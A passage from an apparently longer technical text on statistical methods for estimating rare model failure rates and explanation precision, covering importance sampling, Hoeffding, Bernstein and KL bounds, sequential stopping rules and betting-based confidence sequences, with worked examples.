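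Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model can't be certified as safe, but whether that follows depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the lower bound for Llama rules out a certificate for that prompt. The lower bound for Phi-4 doesn't, since the true probability could still be below the threshold. Certifying a model requires an upper bound that is below the threshold.

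The bounds also depend on the program that labels the answers. For the requests about explosives, the program labeled any answer containing at least one of three chemical names as harmful, so it would have done the same for a refusal that mentioned one.

### Detecting an event and estimating its probability

Seeing an event once takes far fewer draws than measuring how often it happens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a study of memorized text. They give a language model the beginning of a passage from its training data and estimate how likely the model is to reproduce the rest almost word for word.

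The zero-failure rule also gives the number of draws needed to detect such an event. If p = 0.01, the probability that the event never occurs in n draws is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. One occurrence in 299 draws still leaves p uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from less than 0.0001 to almost 0.02.

Estimating p accurately takes many hits. When p is small, the relative standard error (the standard error as a fraction of p) is about one divided by the square root of the number of hits. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits, and 1% takes about 10,000.

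| True probability p | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Draws for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 9,999,900 |

Both columns grow in proportion to 1/p. With ε set to a tenth of p, the number of draws from Hoeffding's formula grows in proportion to 1/p². For p = 0.00001, the formula gives 1.8 × 10¹² draws at 95% confidence.

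Cooper and colleagues avoid most of this work with *beam search*, which builds many continuations in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones, usually 20, after each token. They add up the exact probabilities of the final continuations that nearly match the original text. As with the tree of harmful answers, the total is a lower bound that holds with certainty. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of the estimate from 10,000 draws. It took about as much computation as 20 draws.

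This bound is likely to be much closer to the true probability than the bounds for harmful answers are. For a model to produce a particular 50-token continuation with probability 0.001, it must give each token a probability of 87% on average (as a geometric mean). Such a continuation is easy to find because each token ranks near the top of the model's predictions. A harmful answer can take a huge number of forms, each improbable, so a short search probably finds only a small share of them.

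### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes rare failures more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure how often language models fail at problems they nearly always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁵. At that rate, a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁷ plain draws, as in the last row of the table, each requiring a run of the model.

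One study turned grade-school math problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each and found that models' failures cluster on a few values. In a template about colored balls, 82% of the failures by one model, gpt-oss-20b, involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling variants with 2/7 more often therefore produces more failures from the same number of runs.

Let P(z) be the probability of drawing problem z under the original distribution and Q(z) its probability under the new one. A failure on z scores P(z)/Q(z) instead of 1. If the new distribution produces a problem ten times as often, each failure on it counts a tenth as much, so the average score is still p.

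Suppose one problem in 1,000 contains 2/7, and the model fails on 10% of these and on no others. The model's failure probability is then 0.0001, and estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million plain draws. If we instead make half of our draws contain 2/7, each failure scores 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The variance of a score falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000019, so 1,900 draws give the same standard error. On average, 95 of these draws are failures, so the expected estimate is 95 × 0.002/1,900, or 0.0001, the true failure probability.

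Nobody knows in advance which problems to favor, so Kim and colleagues learn this with the *cross-entropy method*. The method starts with the original distribution, runs the model on a batch of problems, and makes the values that appear in failures more likely in the next batch. After ten rounds, they mix the learned distribution with the original one, so that a share λ of the draws, such as 10%, still comes from the original.

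### Why Hoeffding's number rises

In the example with 2/7, we assumed that the model never fails on other problems. If we could prove that, every score would lie between 0 and 0.002, and Hoeffding's formula would require far fewer draws. But we can't assume it in a test. Problems without 2/7 make up 99.9% of the original distribution and half of the new one, so a failure on one of them would score 0.999/0.5, or almost 2.

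The range of possible scores is therefore twice as wide as with plain draws, and Hoeffding's sample size is four times as large. For an error of 0.00001 at 95% confidence, the sample size rises from 1.8 × 10¹⁰ to 7.4 × 10¹⁰ draws, although the variance is over 500 times smaller. With Kim and colleagues' mixture, a score can be as high as 1/λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.1, so Hoeffding's sample size could be 100 times as large as with plain draws.

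*Bernstein's inequality* preserves part of the gain because it uses the variance σ² as well as b, the largest possible distance between a score and its mean:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) × (2σ²/ε² + 2b/(3ε)).

If we know the variance, this gives 7.6 million plain draws for the same task and about 505,000 with importance sampling. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of draws by a factor of 15 instead of 500, because the large possible scores now account for nearly all of the required sample size.

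Those large scores are a risk. Suppose the model also fails on every problem of some other type, which makes up one problem in 10,000, so that p is really 0.0002. There is a 91% chance that our 1,900 draws contain no such problem, in which case we get an estimate near 0.0001 with a narrow interval around it. If one does turn up, it scores almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.00115, nearly six times the true value. Levy and Katz object to importance sampling because a few draws with large weights can ruin the estimate.

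### What importance sampling achieved

Kim and colleagues calculate their 99% intervals with the normal approximation, which doesn't guarantee that 99% of them will contain the true rate. They checked the intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times, and reported only settings in which 98% to 100% of them contained the true rate. They estimated that rate from a billion simulated draws, too many for an ordinary user to run.

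With λ = 0.1, the study covers 52 combinations of model, template and voting rule. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, where the failure rate was about 0.095% and importance sampling needed 156 times fewer inferences than plain draws for an interval of the same width. The next largest gain was 17-fold, and more than half were below 3-fold.

The model answers each problem several times and fails only if the majority vote is wrong, so the gain depends on the number of votes. On the same template, Gemini's gain was 156 with 16 votes and 1.06 with four. More votes remove random errors and leave systematic ones, which are easier to target. Kim and colleagues note that the method may not help when failures are spread widely.

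The estimates also distinguish models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. But the lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines failure rate of 0.001%.

Where they saw no failures in a million draws, they reported an exact 99% interval from 0 to 0.0000053, which would be low enough to certify five nines. However, they made these draws by reusing stored answers, and for Qwen they had only 16 per problem. Sixteen answers to each of 100,000 problems give only 100,000 independent votes of 16. With that many draws, the upper limit is 0.000053, which is too high.

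Importance sampling can't replace the zero-failure test for the emergency brake either. It helps when the evaluator knows roughly where the failures are, but a certificate also has to cover failures that nobody has thought of. With λ = 0.1, failures that the learned distribution ignores can appear only in the tenth of the draws that come from the original distribution. Ruling them out at the 10⁻⁹ level would therefore take 46 billion draws, ten times as many as plain sampling needs.

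## Stopping early when testing a rule that explains a prediction

Many tests could end after a few dozen draws. Suppose a bank requires its explanations to have a precision of at least 0.9 and plans 14,979 draws, which give a one-sided error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. If the classifier changes its prediction in 30 of the first 50 draws, the other 14,929 are unnecessary. In a *sequential test*, we check the results as draws arrive and stop once they settle the question, while controlling the chance of error throughout. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used this idea in *Anchors* to search for explanations.

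### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule, a short list of conditions that the input meets. For a classifier that predicts which loans will go bad, one rule was a credit score of at most 649. A rule's precision must exceed a threshold T, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95.

The deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed, whereas Anchors starts with an empty rule and adds conditions:

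1. Extend each current rule by one condition, in every possible way.
2. Draw random inputs that satisfy the extended rules, run the classifier on them, and keep the ten rules that seem to have the highest precision.
3. Test whether any of these rules has a precision above T. Of the rules that pass, remember the one that applies to the most inputs.
4. Repeat until no extended rule applies to more inputs than the best one so far.

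For tabular data, Anchors makes each draw by taking a random row from a validation set and replacing the features named in the rule. The other values all come from one real person, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not fit the rule. For example, a rule about having a mortgage can be combined with the values of someone who owns no property.

Giving every rule in step 2 the same number of draws would waste most of them on poor rules. Anchors instead keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit for each rule, calculated from the KL form of the bound. If each limit has at most a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the lower limit after 98 agreements in 100 draws is 0.90, compared with 0.82 from Hoeffding's inequality.

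To find the best rule, Anchors repeatedly makes one draw for the leader, the rule with the highest estimated precision, and one for the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is at most ε above the leader's lower limit. A rule with a precision of 0.5 soon stops getting draws, so most draws go to the rules that are close to the best. Ribeiro and colleagues use ε = 0.1, so Anchors doesn't need to separate rules that are almost equally good. They warn that some comparisons can still take very many draws, and suggest raising ε or capping the number.

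The test in step 3 continues until the lower limit is above T or the upper limit is below T. The published description doesn't specify how these limits account for repeated checks of the results.

### Checking the reported precision by counting

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, compared the precision that Anchors reports with an approximate count. They trained binarized neural networks on three data sets and had Anchors explain 300 predictions from each. They used the counter ApproxMC3 to estimate, for each rule, the share of all inputs satisfying it that got the same prediction.

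Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99, but the counts were much lower:

| Prediction | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Loan outcome | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Return to crime | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The last column counts only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. A gap of 0.34 means the average precision was about 0.65.

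Chance variation in the draws can't explain a gap that large. With T = 0.95 and a 5% chance of error, a rule needs at least 59 draws to pass, even if they all agree. If the rule's precision under Anchors' own sampling were 0.65, the probability of 59 agreements in a row would be about one in 100 billion.

The counter is probably not to blame either, although its formal guarantee was weak. The settings guaranteed each count only to within a factor of 1.8 at 80% confidence, so a counted precision of 0.65 could in principle have been 1. But Narodytska and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the actual error was about 4%. (For the first column, they could have avoided counting altogether by taking 18,445 coin-flip draws per rule, enough for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.)

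The most likely explanation is that the two distributions differ. Anchors copies answers from real people, whereas the count weights every combination of answers equally, however rare. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied their rules to real test data from the same three sources, with different classifiers, the average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. So the rules may hold for most real applicants and fail for combinations that hardly anyone has. The audit shows that a reported precision of 0.99 doesn't hold across all possible inputs, but it doesn't test whether the confidence limits are valid for the distribution Anchors samples.

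### Why repeated looks cause errors

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a 95% interval misses p at one sample size, chosen in advance. If an engineer instead recalculates the interval after every draw and stops when it looks good, the interval has many chances to miss p, and the engineer may stop at a draw where it does.

For p = 0.5, an interval checked only once, after 1,000 draws, has about a 0.7% chance of missing p. If the engineer checks after every draw from the 100th onward, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 6% by draw 1,000, 12% by draw 10,000 and 21% by draw 1,000,000. Each check adds very little to this chance because it shares nearly all its draws with the one before. But when the sample has grown tenfold, nine-tenths of the draws are new, so the average has had another substantial chance to move far enough from p for an interval to miss it.

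The chance of error keeps rising for as long as the engineer watches. At p = 0.5, the interval always extends 2.7 standard deviations of the average on either side. By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the average repeatedly strays from p by almost √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations. This distance grows extremely slowly but without limit, so an engineer who never stops will certainly see the interval miss p.

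Tighter intervals exceed their stated error rate after fewer checks because they have less margin for error. Checking a normal 95% interval at ten equally spaced points gives about a 19% chance that it misses the true value at least once.

### Checkpoints at doubling sample sizes

The simplest repair is to look only a few times and divide δ among the looks. We check the results after n₁ draws, then after 2n₁, 4n₁ and so on, K times in all, and allow each check an error chance of δ/K. By the union bound, the chance that any check goes wrong is at most δ. The one-sided margin of error at a check with n draws is

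√(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

We accept the explanation if the estimate minus the margin is at least T, and reject it if the estimate plus the margin is below T. Otherwise we continue sampling. If we don't want to fix K, we can give the kth check δ/(k(k + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than δ.

Doubling the sample size between checks keeps the number of checks, K, small. Nine checks cover a 256-fold range of sample sizes, and K affects the margin only through a logarithm. The test may use twice as many draws as it needed, but rarely more.

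Suppose T = 0.9 and the true precision is 0.99. With nine checks and δ = 0.05, limiting the error to 0.01 at the last check takes ln(180)/0.0002, or 25,965 draws. We can start at 102 draws and double eight times, ending at 26,112. At that last check, we accept the rule if the estimate is at least 0.91 and otherwise reject it.

At 102 and 204 draws the margin is above 0.1, so even a perfect score isn't enough to pass. At 408 draws the margin is 0.08, and the explanation passes if at most eight draws disagree with the original prediction. This happens in 97.7% of runs, and the rest almost certainly end at the next check. The test therefore takes 417 draws on average, compared with 14,979 for the fixed test.

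With KL limits at the same checkpoints, the explanation passes after 102 draws if at most two disagree, which happens with probability 92%. The average number of draws falls to 110.

If the true precision is very close to 0.9, the test usually runs to the last checkpoint, which takes 74% more draws than the fixed test. Stopping early saves draws because the precision isn't known in advance. A bank that knew the precision was either at least 0.99 or below 0.9 could use a fixed test with 61 draws and accept the rule if at most two of them disagreed. The larger fixed test uses 14,979 draws to distinguish 0.91 from 0.9, and a sequential test takes that many only when necessary.

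### Using the observed variance

Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, replace Hoeffding's margin with one that depends on the standard deviation s of the scores so far. For scores between 0 and 1, the two-sided margin at a single sample size is

s × √(2 ln(3/δ) / n) + 3 ln(3/δ) / n.

The first term is small when the scores vary little, and the second shrinks quickly as n grows. With 99% agreement and δ = 0.05:

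| Draws n | Hoeffding's margin | Variance-based margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

Their stopping rule also divides δ among successive checks. In one version, the shares depend on how many times the sample has grown by a fixed factor, such as 1.1, instead of on the number of draws. An extension of the inequality covers all the sample sizes between one such increase and the next, so the test can stop after any draw without needing a separate share of δ for each one.

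Mnih and colleagues tested a variance-based stopping rule on 0-1 draws with p from 0.01 to 0.99, stopping when the relative error was guaranteed to be at most 10%. Rules based on Hoeffding's inequality needed roughly 1/p times as many draws, or about 100 times as many at p = 0.01. When p was near 0.5, one of the Hoeffding rules did slightly better than the simplest variance-based rule. No rule ever missed by more than 10%, although each was allowed to do so with 10% probability, so the rules were still conservative.

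The variance-based margin doesn't help in the example with T = 0.9. Its second term alone is 0.09 at 204 draws, so the test stops at 408 draws, as it does with Hoeffding's margin. KL limits already use the fact that the variance of a 0-1 score is p(1 − p). Observed variance is more useful for scores with partial credit, where the average alone doesn't determine the variance.

### Betting against a value of p

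A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain p with probability at least 1 − δ. Sampling can stop after any draw, for any reason, without weakening this guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct such sequences from imaginary bets.

Suppose a player starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. If the player plans to stop on reaching $20, the expected wealth when play ends is at most $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is *Ville's inequality*, and it holds however long the game lasts. If bets that would be fair for some value of p have turned $1 into $20, we can reject that value at 95% confidence.

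To test whether the precision is above 0.9, the player bets that the next draw will agree. An agreement multiplies the player's wealth by 1 + 0.1λ and a disagreement multiplies it by 1 − 0.9λ, where λ is the size of the bet. If the precision is exactly 0.9, the average change is zero, and if it is lower, the player loses on average. The player can change λ from draw to draw but has to choose it before seeing the result.

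With λ = 1, each agreement adds 10% to the wealth and each disagreement removes 90% of it. Wealth passes $20 after 32 agreements in a row, or after about 43 draws on average if p = 0.99. This bet is ideal for p = 0.99, where it is the same as Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares the likelihood of the data under p = 0.99 and p = 0.9. A badly chosen λ slows the test but doesn't invalidate it.

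| Test of T = 0.9 | Average draws at p = 0.99 | Most draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed n, Hoeffding | 14,979 | 14,979 |
| Nine checkpoints, Hoeffding | 417 | 26,112 |
| Nine checkpoints, KL limits | 110 | 26,112 |
| Betting with λ = 0.5 | 71 | no limit |
| Betting with λ = 1 | 43 | no limit |

A second player betting on disagreement can reject explanations with a precision below 0.9. If the precision is exactly 0.9, both games may go on forever, so a practical test needs a cap on the number of draws. Even ideal bets need many draws near the threshold, about 5,200 on average at p = 0.91.

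Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct a confidence sequence by playing such a game against every possible value of p at once and keeping the values against which no player has become rich. In each game, they split the starting money between bets that p is higher than the value being tested and bets that it is lower, and they use the mean and variance of the earlier draws to set the size of each bet.

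They also show that the proof of Hoeffding's inequality amounts to a betting game in which the player's expected wealth falls even when the tested value is correct. Fair bets remove that loss. In their simulations, the betting intervals were far narrower than Hoeffding's for scores with low variance, and about as wide as the alternatives for fair coin flips, where the variance is at its maximum.

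The same approach can compare two models. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) uses sequential intervals to test whether two averages differ. A simpler version works for the new classifier that corrected 200 errors on 10,000 test examples and made 100 new ones. We go through the examples in random order and bet a third of our money on the new classifier whenever it disagrees with the old one. It wins two-thirds of these bets, so our wealth reaches $20 after about 55 disagreements on average, or roughly 1,800 examples. If labels are expensive, this saves the bank most of their cost.

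### Stopping after a fixed number of hits

For a rare event, the number of draws needed for a given relative error depends on p, which is unknown. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross published a solution in 2000 that fixes the number of hits (draws that score 1) instead of the number of draws. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* explains that the wait for each hit has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of about the same size. The average of k waits therefore has a relative error of roughly 1/√k, whatever p is.

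*An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) makes this more exact by giving each draw a random duration from an exponential distribution. The total time until the kth hit then follows a gamma distribution in which only the scale depends on p, so the relative error has exactly the same distribution for every p. According to *Approximating the Permanent with Deep Rejection Sampling* (2021), 388 hits are enough for a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence. That takes 776 draws on average when p = 0.5 and 388,000 when p = 0.001. Hoeffding's formula gives about 184 million draws for p = 0.001.

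The full algorithm by Dagum and colleagues also handles scores between 0 and 1. As Mnih and colleagues describe it, the algorithm makes a rough estimate of the mean, uses it to plan an estimate of the variance, and then uses both to choose the number of final draws. It needs at most a constant times as many draws as any other method. In the experiments, however, the variance-based rule often stopped sooner, probably because it uses all its draws for the final estimate.

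The number of draws still grows as 1/p. Paredes, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues (2018), in *Principled Network Reliability Approximation*, point out that this can require too many draws for power or transport networks, because engineers design them to fail rarely. Their paper uses approximate counting instead.

In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) approximate a classifier with a linear model and estimate how often the two agree. Nobody would use an explanation that agrees with the classifier less than 10% of the time, so its exact agreement rate hardly matters. They first reject very poor explanations with a test whose fixed number of draws comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this test takes 183 draws. Only explanations that pass go on to a version of the relative-error algorithm, which is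 fast when agreement is high.

### Early stopping in the linear-model search

The search for the smallest explanation of a linear classifier compares estimated precisions with a random threshold T*. In the published version, each check must be accurate to within a = εγ/log₂ d, where d is the number of features and γ is the allowed chance of an unlucky T*. The number of draws per check is proportional to 1/a², so it grows as 1/γ². Subercaseaux and colleagues list reducing this dependence as future work.

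Most checks don't need that accuracy. If the precision is a distance g from T*, a sequential check can stop after about 1/g² draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. We cap the check at 1/a² draws. Since T* is uniform over an interval of length 2ε, the chance that g falls in any given range of width w is at most w/ε. The average number of draws is then at most the sum of these parts:

- Distances below a have a chance of at most a/ε and take 1/a² draws, which contributes 1/(εa).
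- Distances from a to 2a have the same chance and take at most 1/a² draws, which contributes another 1/(εa).
- Distances from 2a to 4a are twice as likely but take at most a quarter as many draws, which contributes half as much. Each further doubling halves the contribution again.

The total is at most 3/(εa), or 3 log₂ d/(ε²γ), so the expected number of draws grows as 1/γ. Halving γ roughly doubles the draws instead of quadrupling them. The cap is necessary because T* is occasionally extremely close to the precision, and without a cap those cases would make the average number of draws infinite.

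Like the published derivation, this calculation treats the precision as fixed before the algorithm draws T*, even though the search closes in on T*. We can account for this by summing the bound over every precision the search might check near T*. The number of these precisions depends on the classifier but not on γ, so the sum changes the constant, not the 1/γ growth.

For 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, checking a precision fixed in advance would take fewer than 3 million draws on average with doubling checkpoints, compared with 300 million in the published version. The whole search takes only 3,375 draws if any threshold within 0.1 of T is acceptable, so early stopping is worthwhile only if the explanation has to be the smallest for T* itself.

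### When a fixed number of draws is better

Stopping early saves little time when many draws run in parallel. A thousand machines produce 1,000 draws in the time one machine takes to produce one, so a test that needs 43 draws takes as long as a test that needs 417.

A fixed number of draws is also easier to budget for. A bank that hires lawyers to label contracts has to agree on the number of contracts and the price beforehand, and a sequential test could run to its maximum, which is higher than the fixed number.

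Auditors can check a fixed test from the number of draws, the number of hits and how the bank made the draws. For a sequential test, they also need the order of the results, the schedule of checks or bets, and evidence that the bank chose the schedule in advance. They must also check that nobody restarted the test after a bad start.

A test that stops early may settle whether p is above T without estimating p well. With λ = 1 and a true precision of 0.99, 72% of the betting tests stop after 32 agreements in a row, which gives an estimate of 1 for p. An applicant who wants to know the precision itself needs more draws.

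Early stopping helps less when many decisions share the same draws. In the search for certified circuits, each run scores all 3,840 components, so the runs have to continue until every close decision is settled.
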